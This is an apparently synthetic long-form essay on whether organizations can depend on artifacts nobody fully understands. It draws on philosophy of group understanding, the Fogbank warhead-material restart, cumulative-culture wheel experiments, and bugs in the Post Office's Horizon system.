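# Can organizations reliably build things that none of their members understands?

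## What it means for an organization to understand what it builds

An airliner, a telephone network and a large computer program each contain more detail than one person can learn. Companies, laboratories and government agencies build such things by dividing the work: each engineer answers for a small part and relies on colleagues for the rest. Usually someone on staff understands any given part. Sometimes nobody does, because the one expert has retired, because nobody ever worked out why a manufacturing process succeeds, or because a machine produced the design. Whether people can depend on the result is an old question in engineering, and it comes up more often now that AI systems write a lot of software. The question applies to all artifacts, which here means anything people deliberately make to do a job, whether a material, a machine, a program, a contract or a trained neural network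 (a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote).

In February 2026 several well-known people in software discussed this question on LinkedIn. Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who writes about failures in complex systems, collected their posts in *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026) on his blog, Surfing Complexity. Simon Wardley, a writer on business strategy, warned that it is dangerous to build things without understanding the mechanism underneath. Adam Jacob, a software entrepreneur, replied that AI was changing ordinary software development and had proved too useful to go away. Bruce Perens, a founder of the open-source movement, thought Wardley's fear had in a sense already come true, since many programmers have fundamentally wrong mental models of processors and operating systems.

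Hochstein paired these posts with a passage from *Designing Engineers* (1994), by the MIT engineering professor Louis Bucciarelli. Bucciarelli recalled a national conference on technological literacy and used the telephone as an example to ask what it means to know how a device works. A caller knows how to dial. Someone else knows how the handset turns speech into a signal, and others know the exchanges or the long-distance lines. Telephony has so many layers, in so many places, that no one person can ever understand all of it. Hochstein thought all four writers were right in their own ways, and added that AI will worsen a situation that engineers have lived with for a long time.

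That verdict is generous, and it overlooks an ambiguity. "Nobody knows how the whole system works" can mean that each engineer has some part they don't understand, or that there is a part that no engineer understands. The second claim is stronger. If two people each know a different half of a machine, the first claim is true and the second is false. Bucciarelli's telephone example establishes only the first, because when an exchange broke down, the telephone company could send for somebody who knew exchanges. Wardley's warning is strongest when read as the second claim, and the long history of telephony does little to answer that version of it.

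### Understanding as a set of abilities

Understanding an artifact means being able to predict what it will do, explain why, find the cause when it fails, and change it safely. There are philosophical reasons not to also require a feeling of insight or a mental picture. Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, points out that if understanding were a private mental event, nobody could tell whether Euclid understood geometry. And if a very competent person turned out to have an unexpected mental picture, we would widen our idea of the right picture before we denied that the person understood. Delarivière holds that someone understands a thing when they have enough of the abilities appropriate to it.

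Understanding something requires being able to answer more than a fixed set of questions about it. A student who has memorized the answers can pass an exam that asks those questions, but will fail one that asks what would have happened had things been different. An operator who restarts a server from a checklist is in much the same position when the checklist does not work.

Philosophers have drawn up longer lists of the abilities that understanding involves. Alison Hills's list, quoted in full in Boyd's *Group Understanding* (2021), includes following another person's explanation, giving it in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case. Because Hills was concerned with understanding why something is so, her list leaves out the ability to alter it, which engineers need.

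A person can also have one of these abilities without another. Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, gives the example of a visitor who can use a city map to find the station without learning why the road there is so twisty. Likewise, an engineer with a table of measurements may predict the temperature at which a part will fail without knowing why it fails. Understanding is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim that nobody understands an artifact is of little use unless it specifies which ability is missing.

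### One head, many heads, or none

One person can understand the whole of a small artifact, as the author of a short program does. When an artifact is too large for that, the best an organization can have is distributed understanding, in which different people understand different parts, and colleagues can reach someone who understands each part and each interaction between parts. Boyd retells a case from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins in which the crew of the USS Palau brought their ship safely to anchor after a serious malfunction, something neither the captain nor the navigator could have done alone. If colleagues can't reach anyone who understands a particular part or interaction, the organization has a gap in understanding.

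"Member" here means a human. An AI system that answers questions about a program may be very useful to the staff, but it is another artifact that somebody has to understand or check.

The condition that colleagues can reach the person is important to this definition. The engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Nobody knows how large software products work*, reports that at large technology companies only a handful of people, and sometimes nobody, can say whether a certain type of user has access to a certain feature. A healthy team that works on a piece of software every day can usually answer from memory, but reorganizing the team often destroys that knowledge. An organization can thus move from distributed understanding to a gap without any change to its product, as one would expect if, as the computer scientist Peter Naur held, a program exists partly in its programmers' heads. Programmers such as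 Simon Willison (2026) now call a related shortfall cognitive debt.

Engineers can close some of these gaps because they have the code and the product to examine. Goedecke describes engineers who read through the code, try out the product, or force a check to always succeed and watch what happens. This takes time, and the answer may not stay true, since the next change can add an exception.

Distributed understanding also needs constant updating. Richard Cook (2019), in *ACM Queue*, drew on long experience with accidents in medicine and computing to describe the people who keep internet services running. They can't see the software directly, so they infer its condition from their screens and build mental models of it. Because the system keeps changing, a model that was once complete is now out of date, and a recent one covers only part of the system. Cook cites the safety researcher David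 Woods's rule that as a system grows more complex, the accuracy of any one person's model of it falls rapidly.

Cook thought that keeping up was "just" possible, for three reasons. The people who repair these systems are often the people who built them. They can inspect the source code and the running processes in more detail than repairers in any other field can inspect their systems. And failures are frequent enough to keep revealing where someone's model is wrong. An organization that inherits its software from a defunct supplier lacks the first advantage, and one whose product seldom fails lacks the third.

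### Whether a group can understand what no member does

Perhaps an organization can understand something even when its members do not. People attribute understanding to groups, as when they say that a laboratory understands a virus. Boyd distinguishes two accounts of such talk. On the deflationary account, a group understands something if and only if all or most of its members do. On the inflationary account, the group's understanding does not depend solely on whether its members understand. Boyd finds problems with both.

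A story about two historians of Rome shows the trouble with the deflationary account. One historian explains the fall of the empire by barbarian invasions and the other by corruption. In the story, both causes were real and either would have been enough by itself, so each historian understands the fall to a degree. But together they have no consistent explanation, and anyone who consulted them both would come away confused. The group therefore doesn't understand the fall, even though each member does. Boyd calls this the problem of different bases.

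Majority voting raises a further difficulty, because two equally plausible ways of voting can give opposite results about whether a group understands something. Suppose an event has two causes, *q* and *r*, and understanding it requires accepting both. Member A accepts only *q*, member B accepts only *r*, and member C accepts both. If they vote on each cause separately, both causes pass two to one, and the group has the full explanation. If they vote on the full explanation, it fails two to one, because only C accepts it.

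The inflationary account avoids the counting, but it has to explain how a group can grasp the link between a fact and the reasons for it when perhaps no member does. Boyd answers with an analogy to four friends who pull a drowning man from a river with a rope that none of them could have held alone. Similarly, a group grasps a fact and its reasons if the group represents them, in whatever form, and its members rely on one another, each recognizing that they contribute to a shared goal and could not reach it alone.

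Two car repair shops illustrate the idea. Both employ equally good specialists, but in one they trust each other and talk, while in the other they work in isolation and keep double-checking. A car comes in with an odd noise caused jointly by a brake fault and an alignment fault. Either shop might stop the noise, but only the staff of the first would be likely to find out why it occurred and warn the owner about similar trouble. Boyd adds that in a large laboratory, teams can rely on each other, so not everyone has to depend directly on everyone else.

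Delarivière offers a different defence of group understanding, in which a group counts as a knower in its own right if it meets two conditions. Crediting the group with beliefs, aims and methods must help us predict or explain what it does, and there must be no straightforward way to translate that description into one about its members. A class of randomly chosen people who pass round an exam paper, each adding answers, fails the first condition because the result is a patchwork. A class that writes down whatever most of its members agree on may meet the first but fails the second, since "the class thinks" is just short for "most of them think". Delarivière also imagines a planet on which every inhabitant plays the part of one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet as a whole passes the exam, regardless of what its inhabitants know about the subject. Anyone who denies that the planet understands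 would have to explain how it differs from the expert. Delarivière leaves open whether any real group qualifies.

Ludwig (2015), in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, accepts that such a group is conceivable but denies that the usual examples provide one. When four people lift a piano, there is no fifth lifter. "We lifted the piano" means that each of us was an agent of a single event, the piano's going up. Ludwig treats the assembly of a radio in the same way. Each worker knows some of the steps, and their combined knowledge is like a house design split across separate blueprints for each floor, where the full design exists but no super-mind contains it.

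Ludwig gives the example of people crossing a lawn, who tend to follow the tracks of earlier walkers. Under the right conditions, the resulting paths come close to the shortest network that connects all the buildings. Finding that network is a hard mathematical problem, but Ludwig denies that the walkers solved it, because nobody had set out to. If that is right, a group can arrive at a very good design even if neither the group nor any of its members understands it.

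For someone deciding whether to rely on an artifact, the dispute matters less than it first appears. Boyd and Ludwig disagree about who has the understanding in the repair shop, but as Boyd describes the shop, the mechanics each have pieces of it in their heads. Delarivière's planet is the only case in which no one has such pieces, and no company works like that planet.

Malfatti makes the boldest claim, that a group can understand a phenomenon which none of its members understands. Her main example is a group of science teachers who privately deny that humans are changing the climate, yet study the theory thoroughly to answer their pupils' questions. The teachers lack commitment to the theory, but each of them can already explain it and draw predictions from it. If understanding is judged by abilities, each teacher understands much more than Malfatti allows, and the example gives no reason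 to expect that a company could trace a fault that is beyond all of its engineers. Whatever one thinks about group minds, the practical test is to give the staff the broken artifact, let them confer, and see whether they can find the cause. If they cannot, there is a gap in the organization's understanding.

### Modules, interfaces and the pairs between them

Distributed understanding is possible because engineers divide artifacts into modules, parts that one team can build and change largely on its own. Modules connect through interfaces, which are agreed statements of what a module accepts, what it returns and under what conditions. Anyone who uses a module learns its interface and ignores how it works inside. A programmer who requests a customer's address from a database does not need to know how the database arranges its records, and the database team can rearrange them as long as the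 same request still returns the same address. Each person needs to understand only the inside of one module and a few interfaces, however large the whole artifact becomes.

The scheme depends on the interface specifying everything that matters, and it rarely does. Suppose that after the rearrangement the address arrives a second later than before, and a payment module times out after half a second. Payments now fail. The database team has still met the written specification and the payment team has changed nothing, so neither module is faulty as its own team understands it.

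Goedecke gives a commercial reason why such interactions multiply. Companies earn money from features that open a product to more customers, such as translation into other languages, controls for large organizations, and a version that customers can run on their own machines. Each of these affects every other feature. Once a product has policy controls, for example, every later feature needs a policy control. Eventually nobody can say whether a European business customer who runs the software on its own machines is entitled to a particular function. Much of this behaviour results from how default settings happen to combine, without anyone having decided on it, and the people who try to document it are discovering it for the first time.

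The number of pairs of modules that somebody must understand grows much faster than the number of modules. An artifact with *n* modules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 modules make 4,950 pairs. If somebody understands the interaction in 99% of those pairs, about 50 remain that nobody understands. To bring the expected number below one, the staff would have to understand about 99.98% of them. With 200 modules there are 19,900 pairs, and 99% coverage leaves 199 that nobody understands. Some faults arise only when three modules interact, and 100 modules make 161,700 groups of three.

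These figures are an upper limit, because in a well-designed artifact most pairs never affect each other. If each of the 100 modules interacts with only six others, there are 300 pairs to understand, and 99% coverage leaves three gaps. This reduction is the main benefit of good interfaces. A feature that touches everything takes it away, because it can add as many as 99 interactions.

Gaps of this kind are also hard to find. Cook observes that a fault requires little coordination when it stays inside one component that one team maintains. In harder cases, the symptoms appear so far from the source that it is unclear whose knowledge would help. Cook also notes that software and staff tend to become divided along similar lines. If so, different teams will often maintain different modules, and no one will be responsible for how those modules interact.

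### Reliability and the ways of checking it

An artifact can work despite gaps in the organization's understanding of it. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors had good reason to trust it for headaches long before the pharmacologist John Vane explained how it works in 1971.

An artifact is reliable under tested conditions if it works repeatedly in the circumstances in which people have tried it. It is reliable under change if it keeps working, or people can repair it, when its inputs, its surroundings, the staff or the artifact itself change. Cook asks how long a web business would keep running if everyone who looks after it suddenly stopped work. Many such businesses have problems that need intervention several times a week, and some several times a day. The service looks dependable to its customers, but much of that dependability comes from the staff and would not last long without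 them.

People can establish that an artifact is reliable under tested conditions without understanding how it works, by using an independent check, which may be a test, a comparison or a proof. In a test, the most familiar of these, someone runs the artifact on chosen inputs and looks at the results. Trying every input is often impractical. A routine that combines two 32-bit numbers, an ordinary size in computing, has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years. Testers therefore try a sample and have to assume that the cases they skipped resemble the cases they ran. In a comparison, someone looks for differences between the results of two artifacts that do the same job. A disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, but agreement proves less, since both may contain the same mistake.

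A machine-checked proof shows that an artifact meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the artifact is supposed to do. A small trusted program verifies every step, so nobody has to follow the reasoning, and the proof can cover all possible inputs. Somebody still has to understand the specification, because an artifact can meet a specification that is itself mistaken. The proof also depends on assumptions about things outside it, such as the hardware.

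Long use is also evidence of reliability. If an artifact's true failure rate were 3 in 1,000, the chance of it running 1,000 times without a failure would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. After such a record, one can therefore be roughly 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000. This assumes that the runs are independent and that future runs will be like past ones, and change undermines the second assumption. Cook found that long-term collections of incidents are rarely useful in internet services, because continuous change keeps moving where the next failure occurs. A record of use is most informative when the artifact, its job and its surroundings stay the same.

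For some systems, checks and workarounds may be the sensible choice from the start. In *systems that defy understanding*, the programmer Nelson Elhage lists several kinds, including large networks of cooperating computers, where he found detailed understanding impossible or a waste of time compared with other strategies. But a failed check shows only that something is wrong. An organization that cannot find the cause may still be able to go back to the last version that passed, or replace the faulty part with one from another supplier. If it can do neither, somebody has to work out what went wrong.

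## How a warhead material was made without anyone knowing why it worked

In March 2007 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that builds nuclear warheads, was trying to make a material codenamed Fogbank. An earlier generation of workers had made it for years, but the new batches were unusable. The old factory no longer existed, and no other factory made Fogbank.

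Fogbank is a material used in the W76, a warhead carried by Trident submarine missiles. Its composition and exact purpose are secret, but the head of the NNSA told senators in 2007 that it was an "interstage material". According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, outside experts take this to mean that it sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb. The fission explosion in the first stage would turn it into superheated plasma, which would set off fusion in the second. The experts also believe Fogbank is an aerogel, an extremely light solid with gas in its pores. Nobody can test such a material in ordinary use, and the United States stopped its underground nuclear tests in 1992.

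### Production, closure and restart

Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank from 1975 until 1989, when W76 production ended. In the early 1990s officials decided to end Fogbank production permanently and dismantle the factory. They kept only a pilot plant with a few machines for making test quantities.

In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the W76, and the NNSA needed Fogbank again. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published a detailed account of what followed, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The agency rated Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and drew up a sensible plan. It would open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the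 pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make.

The agency carried out little of this plan on time. It ran the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003 and then moved the money to other warheads. When work resumed in 2004, the staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, but they ran fewer trials than planned. The new factory, the first at Y-12 in 30 years, was due to start in March 2005 but started about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over which safety rules applied.

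The agency had dropped the substitute at the start because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, it had warned against exactly this reasoning, "we did it before so we can do it again". The agency also had better reasons for the decision. It could not show with the computer models of the time that the substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred a material already proven in nuclear tests.

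In March 2007, the NNSA found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for the weapons laboratories and factories, but still missed its September 2007 date for the first refurbished warhead. Successful production began in spring 2008, and the first warhead was ready that September.

### The missing impurity

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the nuclear part of the refurbished W76, explained the fault in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. According to The War Zone's summary of the article, staff had rebuilt the process from historical records, and the Fogbank they made was faulty because it was purer than the original.

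The chemistry is secret, but the order of events is fairly clear. In the old process, one ingredient contained a substance that formed an impurity during production. The impurity slightly changed Fogbank's structure, and a later stage of the work depended on that change. Modern cleaning methods removed the substance, so too little of the impurity formed to change the structure as needed.

The first makers had met their quality standard without knowing any of this. They had also had production failures like those of 2007, and had evidently got past them without identifying what the impurity did. They would not have learned this from their inspections, because people usually treat an impurity as contamination and set only a maximum for it, so a batch with too little passes.

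In the 1980s, the makers of Fogbank could predict that a batch made in the usual way would pass, but they couldn't have explained why. They didn't understand how the cleaning of an ingredient affected the structure of the finished material. Someone who knew everything about either the cleaning or the later stages could still have missed the connection. This gap did no harm while the cleaning stayed the same. Fogbank was reliable under the conditions in which it was tested, including nuclear explosions.

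Such a fact is hard to recover from the product itself. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study in which volunteers made baskets, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) write that a person who finds a discarded tool might work out how it was made from its shape and evident purpose, but that this becomes increasingly implausible when the link between how a thing is made and what it does is obscure. Someone examining a basket can see how it was woven, but someone examining a sample of old Fogbank would find many traces of its manufacture and no sign of which one matters.

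Once the investigators knew what the impurity did, the fix was straightforward. They worked out how much of it the material needed, added it in a separate step and monitored it from then on. Although the 2008 team lacked its predecessors' experience, it understood the impurity's role in Fogbank better than they had.

Most of the public evidence comes from the organizations involved, and outsiders can't check it against the chemistry. The central claim is easier to trust, because a weapons laboratory has little to gain from announcing that its predecessors did not know why their material worked.

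The NNSA's assurances about the new material call for more caution. In a list of questions and answers from August 2009, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduced in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency four times described the new Fogbank as "as good as, if not better than" the original. Its evidence was that the material met its design requirements. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the old requirements had left out something essential, although the new list adds at least one item. The Navy trusted the original because of its record in nuclear tests, and nobody has exploded a warhead containing the new version. That record applies to the new version only if the two materials match in every respect that matters, and people can compare only the properties they have thought to measure.

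### Lost knowledge or poor management

GAO put the cost at $69 million and the delay at a year. The cost included $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant in Texas on standby. Some popular accounts give a total of $92 million because they count the $23 million twice. While the Navy waited, it had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads.

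GAO blamed the agency's failure to follow its own plan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009), went further, arguing that poor planning and managerial incompetence mattered at least as much as the lack of trained workers or modern factories. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, in *Curating the Stockpile*, concluded from the Los Alamos article that the agency had only needed to put some emphasis on restarting production. Both groups were answering people who used Fogbank as an argument for new warheads or new factories, so they had a reason to play down the technical difficulty, while their opponents had a reason to play it up.

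The dates support the case against the managers. The agency needed about a year to get from the bad batches of March 2007 to successful production. If the factory had opened on time, the same failures might have appeared around March 2006, and a year's investigation would have ended before the first warhead was due. GAO noted that the factory's delay was almost exactly as long as the programme's. Better management could probably have saved the year and the cost of the standby. But the ingredient would have been just as pure, so somebody would still have had to find the missing impurity. The closest available figure for the cost of not knowing why the material worked is the $22 million spent on production problems, less than a third of the total.

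GAO wrote that the NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". The NNSA rejected this in its 2009 answers, saying that it had not forgotten the recipe and had lost only experienced staff. This dispute is about what people knew in 1989, which did not include the role of the impurity. Even with perfect archives, staff who followed the recipe with modern ingredients would have made Fogbank that was too pure.

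Keeping the factory open might have helped for a different reason. In a running factory, changes tend to come one at a time. If batches had begun to fail soon after workers adopted a new cleaning method, they would have suspected it and could have gone back to the old one to see whether the failures stopped. The restart changed the building, equipment, staff, safety rules and ingredients together, so it was hard to tell what had caused a bad batch.

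GAO's investigators found another material problem in the same period, in the refurbishment of the B61 bomb. Tests showed that an old plastic component did not work properly under certain conditions, so the NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a better plastic and failed. The engineers had run the tests correctly, but the conditions came from 1960s military requirements that the armed forces no longer used and nobody had checked for years. The military command took two years to tell the NNSA that they were outdated, and changing the requirement took another two. The agency then reused the old plastic from dismantled bombs.

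GAO later reported that the NNSA had improved its budgeting and some of its construction planning, but unrealistic schedules persisted in four newer warhead programmes. After Fogbank, the agency also needed another material that it had stopped making. In November 2026 the Department of Energy announced, in *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years*, that the country could again produce this specialized weapons material, apparently a metal alloy.

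### A wheel that got faster

Nobody measured what Fogbank's first makers understood, so the case doesn't show how far a group can improve something it doesn't understand. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues tested this in a laboratory in Lille by asking French students to speed up a wheel.

The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴, or 20,736, possible arrangements. How long it took to roll down a sloping track about a metre long depended on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Moment of inertia measures how hard it is to get a wheel spinning, and it is lower when the weights are close to the axle. A centre of mass that started above the axle and slightly downhill of it gave the wheel a push at the start. The fastest wheels were a compromise, because moving a weight outwards to get this push also made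 the wheel harder to spin.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Part of each student's pay depended on how the next one did, which gave them a reason to leave a good wheel behind. After the trials, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and had to say which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there would be no difference.

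Average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour on the first students' last trial to 145.7 after five students. The best possible speed was about 154, so the chains achieved over 70% of the available improvement in four handovers. Average test scores went from 4.60 out of ten to 4.47. Guessing would give 3.3, so the first students already knew a little about such wheels, but the fifth students knew no more than the first despite having much better wheels.

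A chain tried at most 25 arrangements, about 0.1% of the total. Even if those 25 were picked at random, the best of them would on average beat about 96% of all possible arrangements, so keeping the best of a few attempts can produce a good design without any understanding. The students also had some idea of what to try. They tended to put the centre of mass either at the axle or above and downhill of it, and so avoided many of the worst wheels.

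The finding about speed is firmer than the finding about understanding. The researchers' 95% interval for the change in test score ran from a fall of 0.34 points per student to a rise of 0.25. A rise of 0.25 at each of four handovers would add up to a full point out of ten, so the experiment rules out a large gain in understanding but not a modest one.

In a second set of 14 chains, students could also pass on a theory of up to 340 characters about what made the wheel fast. Speed rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding again barely changed, though the last students did slightly better on the test. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, and only 6 one that covered both. The other 18 received irrelevant theories.

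The half-right theories narrowed what students tried. Students who had read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. A balanced wheel has its centre of mass on the axle, so these students seldom saw the effect of moving the centre of mass elsewhere. They did better than other students on the test questions about inertia and worse on those about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass built lopsided wheels, and they did better on the centre of mass questions and worse on the inertia ones.

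The researchers also looked at students who had received no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels, and found the same lopsided knowledge. This suggests that the narrow range of trials caused it. With two variables, the gain in knowledge about one roughly cancelled the loss on the other, but if there were 20, a theory about one could lead people to neglect the other 19.

### The replication

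Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues doubted the result about understanding and ran a similar experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). François Osiurak gave the background in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. His team had noticed that "no difference" was never the right answer to any of the ten questions. Test-takers may assume that right answers are spread evenly over the options. If so, they would choose "no difference" about a third of the time and be wrong each time they did.

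This would lower the scores of all five students in a chain, so it could not by itself erase a real improvement. But it would shrink any improvement by about a third, which matters in an experiment with only 14 chains and ten questions.

Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle in place of the wooden one. They wrote two new tests of 24 questions each, with four possible answers and no "no difference" option. They also gave the tests to a control group that had never worked with the wheel, which helps distinguish what people learn during the task from what they already knew. This time, both understanding and speed increased along the chains.

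The newer tests had more questions and lacked the misleading option, so they are probably the better measure. The first experiment did not rule out a modest rise in understanding, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. It is still unclear whether better understanding made the wheels faster, because later students inherited better wheels and may have gained their understanding from them. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues have since argued for a larger role for reasoning, against the view that technology advances mostly because people copy blindly and keep whatever works better.

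Neither experiment tested how well a group does when its members can pool what they know, as they normally can in an organization. According to *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, a later critique, each participant passed results to the next one in line. Colleagues in a workshop can also talk, watch each other and ask why.

Whichever side of the dispute is right, people in both experiments who at best partly understood the physics brought a device closer to its best performance by keeping what worked. If Osiurak's team is right, they also gained some understanding, because they were watching their own trials and thinking about them. An engineer who leaves the trials to a computer can't count on learning from them in the same way.

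### When an unnoticed condition changes

If a condition never varies while people improve something by trial and selection, the trials can't show whether it matters, and usually nobody writes it down.

The wheel had such a condition. A lever held it in the same position before every run, with two of its spokes level. If a new assistant started it a quarter turn further back, a lopsided wheel whose centre of mass used to begin above the axle and downhill of it would now begin with it above the axle and uphill, and would set off in the wrong direction. A perfectly balanced wheel would be unaffected. The students' records listed the positions of the weights and the resulting speeds, so they wouldn't explain why a proven design had failed. Someone who understood why the lopsided wheel was fast would check the starting position first. Fogbank failed in much the same way when the ingredient became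 cleaner.

An organization's next step depends on how easily it can run more trials. Students who faced the new starting position could search again from scratch, and would probably find a good wheel in 25 more runs of half a minute each. The NNSA had a new factory, a secret and hazardous process and a deadline. It could not make thousands of slightly different batches to see which ones passed, so it had to find the cause. Computers let engineers run millions of trials when they evolve circuits or train neural networks, but even a million trials don't test the effect of a condition that stays the same in all of them.

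An organization can deliberately vary some conditions of a process before they change on their own. If the first makers of Fogbank had run a few batches with ingredients from a different supplier, or ingredients cleaned more thoroughly than usual, they might have discovered the impurity while the factory and its staff were still there. But they would have needed a reason to try this, and people seldom have one when a process keeps passing inspection.

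## The Post Office's Horizon system and other inherited software

An organization that takes over a program may have nobody who knows how the lines of code affect one another, or why the programmers wrote them that way. Software should still be harder to lose than Fogbank, because the code is a complete set of instructions that the organization can copy exactly and read line by line.

The best-documented case of the harm this can do is Horizon, the computer system that British post offices have used for sales and accounts since 1999. From 2000 to 2013 the Post Office prosecuted people who ran or worked in its branches because Horizon showed money missing. Often no money was missing. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) found that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that many thousands had been held responsible for losses that did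 not exist. Ignorance of the software explains only part of the harm, because some people knew a good deal about its faults.

### What Horizon did

Most of the technical evidence comes from a lawsuit by about 555 claimants, mainly subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run branches under contract. The High Court (2019) settled the technical questions in a judgment known as "Horizon Issues". The judge described the engineering separately in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), which draws on two expert witnesses, Jason Coyne for the subpostmasters and Robert Worden for the Post Office.

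Horizon began as a project to pay welfare benefits by card. ICL Pathway, part of a company that Fujitsu later absorbed, won the contract in 1996. The partners abandoned the scheme in 1999, and the Post Office and Pathway agreed to use the work to computerize branches. The first version, now called Legacy Horizon, relied on Riposte, another company's program, to store data and send messages. Horizon Online replaced it in 2010, and another version followed in 2017.

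Horizon handled about six million transactions a day and had more than 100,000 documents describing it, but most of its calculations were simple addition. Worden thought it was probably no more complex than the systems at big banks he had worked for, which had parts that "nobody dares touch". Fraser accepted that Horizon's age and odd origins did not by themselves show how well it worked.

Horizon also had an old independent check, double-entry bookkeeping. When a branch sells a book of stamps for £8.40, its cash goes up by £8.40 and its stock goes down by the same amount, so the total does not change. A mistake in only one of the two entries changes the total, and a bookkeeper can trace it to a date and a transaction. But if a computer records a whole transaction twice, each pair of entries adds up to zero, so the books still balance. Someone has to count the cash in the till to notice the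 error.

When the cash in a till doesn't match Horizon's records, the count alone can't show why. A clerk may have stolen or miscounted money, or the software may have recorded money that never arrived. The Post Office treated Horizon's figure as correct and held the subpostmaster liable for the difference.

### An £8,000 transfer that became £32,000

Some remote places have an outreach branch, a part-time service in a van or a village hall, run by the subpostmaster of a larger branch nearby. In October 2015 the subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to transfer £8,000 in cash to an outreach branch, but Horizon recorded £32,000.

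The fault arose from the interaction of two scripts, or short sequences of instructions. One ran after a user logged on, and the other forced a user to log out. Sometimes the log-out script failed to close the log-on script properly, and the log-on script stayed on a list of unfinished tasks. When the user logged on again and recorded a cash delivery, Horizon treated the delivery as unfinished because the list was not empty. The delivery screen stayed open with the Enter key still active, and each press recorded the same delivery again. At Dalmellington somebody pressed it three more times, so Horizon showed four deliveries of £8,000 and the outreach branch appeared to be short by £24,000.

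Fujitsu's engineers then looked for other cases. Every pouch of cash was supposed to have its own barcode, so they searched their files for pouches that Horizon had recorded more than once. They found 112 possible cases since February 2010. Sixty-five were in the first twelve months, and after that there were between 6 and 16 a year. Fujitsu had applied fixes in April 2010 and January 2011, which probably removed the most common trigger and left others in place. Its expert support unit had received no calls about the 96 cases before 2015.

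The bug stayed hidden for so long partly because the Post Office was good at correcting its effects. In 108 of the 112 cases, either the Post Office had issued a correction or the subpostmaster had reversed the duplicate. The Post Office issued about 20,000 such corrections a year, so the bug accounted for roughly one in a thousand. A duplicate caused by the software also looked exactly like one caused by a clerk entering a pouch twice. The Post Office's barrister made this point in its defence, but Fraser thought it helped the subpostmasters, since people could mistake the bug for human error.

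According to the evidence at the trial, nobody ended up paying for a shortfall caused by this bug. But for more than five years, neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office knew the bug existed. Nobody fully understood how the two scripts interacted, and each correction removed a symptom that might have led someone to the problem.

### What Fujitsu knew and what the courts heard

Another fault, the Callendar Square bug, came from Riposte, which sometimes failed to release a lock on data, so records did not copy across properly. A subpostmaster who moved cash between two of a branch's stock units, which keep separate accounts, could then find the transfer recorded twice. Fraser found that its effects lasted from 2000 to 2010.

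Fujitsu's support staff knew about the problem. One of them, Anne Chambers, wrote in a February 2006 email that it had "been around for years" and affected a number of sites most weeks. Fraser found that nobody had told the subpostmasters.

Within a year Chambers testified in the Post Office's lawsuit against Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, for £22,963.34. Post Office Scandal's *Ecce Chambers*, a journalist's account of her later evidence to the Inquiry, quotes the judge's January 2007 summary of her testimony. When Castleton asked about another branch, Chambers recognized it as Callendar Square and agreed that Horizon had caused the trouble there, but said there was no evidence of this at Castleton's branch. That may have been true of this bug. But if the summary is complete, the judge heard about a fault at only one branch, although her email had described one that affected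 several branches a week. He concluded that Horizon was working properly "in all material respects" and that the loss was real, and Castleton went bankrupt.

In November 2013 Chambers investigated a complaint from a subpostmaster with three branches, one of which kept showing sudden losses of thousands of pounds. Post Office trainers and auditors had visited, watched the losses appear and concluded that he was doing nothing wrong. Chambers checked the figures behind the most recent loss, found that Horizon had added them up correctly and knew of no fault that would explain it. After an hour and 16 minutes she closed the log as "No fault in product" and gave the cause as "User", blaming the subpostmaster for a loss she could not explain. She told the Inquiry that she had been frustrated at not finding the cause and had not handled the complaint well, though she still saw no sign of a system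 error. She had already agreed that unknown system problems were one possible cause of such losses.

In a third case, several people each knew part of the explanation. Horizon Online kept some old records that it should have deleted, and a year later it used them again as if they were current. One branch appeared to lose £9,799.88. In 2011/12 the two branches with the largest discrepancies told the Post Office, which could see the effect in its own records. The Post Office wrote off the amounts and did not ask Fujitsu to investigate. The error came back the next year, and a branch's report reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013. Fujitsu's engineers found the cause by 28 February, and could have done so a year earlier if anyone had sent them the symptoms.

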